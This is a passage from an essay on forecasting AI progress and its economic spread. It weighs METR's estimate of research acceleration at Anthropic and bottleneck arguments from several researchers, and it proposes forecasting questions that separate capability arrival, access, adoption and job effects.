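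These methods draw heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than four independent results would be. Lifland and colleagues suspect that workers' own estimates are too high. When they also required the full model to match a much smaller acceleration in May 2026, its forecast moved later.

Looking only at the fastest lab is a reasonable way to judge when such an AI will arrive, because only one company has to build it. But the measurement is uncertain, and outsiders can't check it. Lorica reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other labs, and that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

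The group's forecasts also change a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward again. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's founders, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts got slightly shorter in August and much shorter in November. Updating a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but if the central date can move by years within twelve months, the range around it should also be wide.

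None of this changes the diffusion gap. The top of the group's range is a 65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Combined with Alexander's 25% chance of a gap under three years, that gives about a 16% chance that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2030. The chance would be higher if AI that arrived this early also spread unusually fast, as the group would probably expect. In their update, Lifland and colleagues did not forecast mass unemployment in 2028.

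### Do labs face bottlenecks too?

The usual reply to the AI Futures Project is that labs have weak links too. Researchers have to run experiments, which need chips, and people still have to decide which results matter.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study, tries to estimate how large these bottlenecks are. Models improve through more computing power for training and through better methods, and the two effects multiply. Suppose each contributed half of past progress. If overall progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 after allowing for uncertainty.

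Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra chips, the pace of progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so they have to work four times as fast to double it and nine times as fast to triple it. New ideas also get harder to find once a lab has used up the easy ones. Cotra estimates that researchers would work about ten times as fast, close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. Cotra stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, and the polls are weak evidence.

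On this account, bottlenecks already hold the lab back a lot, since a tenfold gain for researchers only doubles the pace of progress. The lab's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI would have to keep getting more useful to maintain the faster pace.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more chips. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for the tests. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress on methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With no extra chips, researchers have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. If the lab doubles its chips for experiments, they only have to work twice as fast.

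Allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, not 80%. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't explain the acceleration, but that conclusion doesn't cover chips used for experiments. With a 50% share, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.4 times as fast, or about 1.2 times using METR's lower figure for overall progress, which includes other labs. Lifland and colleagues' dates would then be too early, though it is hard to say by how much without rerunning their model.

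On Tadepalli's account, AI made the extra chips worth buying, which partly supports the people Tadepalli criticises. The disagreement matters most for what happens next, because an acceleration that depends on chips can continue only as fast as factories supply them. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028. Governments could also limit such an acceleration more easily, and Tadepalli favours rules that restrict computing power for research.

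Kwa, another METR researcher, has looked at the part of researchers' work that isn't coding. If that work took half their time and they could not do without it, even infinitely fast coding would at most double their code output. Anthropic's engineers already add about five times as much code to the shared codebase as they did in December 2025. So either AI has taken over much of the other work too, or a lot of the new code isn't worth much. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with parts of the analysis.

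METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.) People outside the company therefore have to trust METR. METR has no product to sell and has contradicted Anthropic on other points, so it deserves considerable trust, but its conclusion covers only a short period.

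An AI lab's bottlenecks differ from a hospital's, so how fast one changes is poor evidence of how fast the other will. Labs wait mainly for chips and experiments, which money can buy, while hospitals wait for regulators, insurers and patients. The slow spread of AI in medicine therefore doesn't show that a lab will soon hit a limit, and a doubling of progress at Anthropic doesn't show that hospitals will change any faster.

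### Writing better questions

Forecasters can apply all this by asking about each quantity separately. Here is one way to do it for office work:

| Quantity | Example of a question | What to measure | Who is likely to know most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | By 31 December 2029, will an AI agent complete 80% of a set of unseen office projects well enough for clients to accept, for no more than a professional's fee? | Tests of the newest models, including unreleased ones | Lab staff, and outside evaluators with access |
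| Access | Within a year of that date, will people outside the lab be able to use the agent? | Release dates, thefts, published weights | Security specialists and regulators |
| Use | Within five years of that date, will AI produce half of the finished claims decisions at the ten largest American insurers? | Firms' records of finished work | People who run, insure and regulate such firms |
| Effect on jobs | Within five years of that date, will those insurers employ a third fewer claims staff? | Payroll records, compared with similar jobs that use little AI | Labour economists |

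The questions about use and jobs depend on the arrival question, so nobody can score them until the capability exists, which may take decades. It helps to ask about easier thresholds too. The best agent now completes about 16% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so forecasters could estimate how long firms would take to hand over such work once an agent reaches 30%, and then 50%. Karger and colleagues used a similar design when they asked for economic forecasts under fixed descriptions of AI in 2030. Asking how long adoption would take after the threshold, as well as the year it would happen, would also keep people from mistaking a late arrival for slow diffusion.

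In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027 at all, but puts the chance at around 6% by Redwood's own definition. It asks for a more precise definition of powerful AI and dated predictions for the steps on the way, which would have let other people check the forecast long before the deadline.

Thresholds need to be exact because people disagree about whether models have already met vague ones. One reader of Astral Codex Ten thinks Anthropic's Fable model can already do 90% of knowledge work. Another says it clearly can't, because it still writes nonsense and refuses simple tasks involving biology. The two have probably seen similar results, so they differ mostly in what they count as doing the job. A good forecasting question specifies the success rate, the cost, how much help people may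 give and who judges the result. It should also give a full date, since "by 2027" can mean the start of the year or the end.

An exact threshold can narrow a dispute without settling it. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" roughly as progress at twice the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI helped much, where AI is plausibly the cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR found that plausible even for the July models, though it agreed with the company that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagree about whether the speedup, which is uncertain, is just above or just below two, a much narrower question than whether AI is "transforming research".

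Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In surveys, AI researchers' answers have implied later dates when they were asked for the chance of an event by a fixed year than when they were asked for the year when the chance would reach a fixed level. Asking half of the forecasters each way would show how much the wording affects their answers.

Forecasters should also score each quantity separately, because a single overall figure can hide large differences between them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. But a critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts noted that the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while the leading lab's revenue was at 80%. Revenue has since overtaken the scenario,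 and the AI Futures Project estimates that the research speed-up is now five months ahead of it.

Some indicators mix capability with use. Revenue, for example, depends on both how good a model is and how many customers have adopted it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used revenue as one way to forecast when AI will fully automate coding. If customers are slow to adopt AI, this method will make full automation look further away than it is. The group prefers its other method, which extends the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers at the labs. That trend measures capability more directly, as long as the engineers report their gains accurately.

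Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The data on computing power could help settle the argument between Tadepalli and METR. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its data, since a lab could otherwise choose whichever measures suit it. These figures would be useful for forecasting when AI capabilities will arrive and the risks inside a lab, but would reveal almost nothing about how insurers or schools will use AI.

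Asking about capability and use separately also lets us weight insiders' views differently on each. On capability, insiders have seen models that nobody else has. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models this autumn could argue that progress had not sped up apart from one jump, but the unreleased models made that hard to maintain. Greenblatt, a careful outside analyst, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put its own figure at 1.5 or more. Unless Tadepalli is right about the chips, the insiders were closer.

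When people who see AI capability jumps firsthand make forecasts about a particular industry, their view deserves less weight than that of the people who work in it. Two readers of Astral Codex Ten described the same 18 months. One, who leads a software team, said the job had become almost unrecognisable. The other, at a state agency, said nothing had changed and the agency might soon go backwards because its IT department couldn't keep its software up to date. Although the software lead probably knows more about what the next model will do, the state employee knows far more about when the agency will use it.

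The weight given to each forecaster can change a combined forecast a great deal. Suppose a lab employee gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to handle insurance claims by 2030 and, if it can, an 80% chance that insurers will hand over most claims to it within five years. An insurance manager gives 20% and 10%. Multiplying each person's two probabilities gives 48% and 2%, which average to 25%. If we instead give the lab employee two-thirds of the weight on capability and a quarter of the weight on use, the combined estimates are 47% and 27.5%, which multiply to about 13%. These weights are a judgement, and it would be better to base them on scored forecasts than on job titles.
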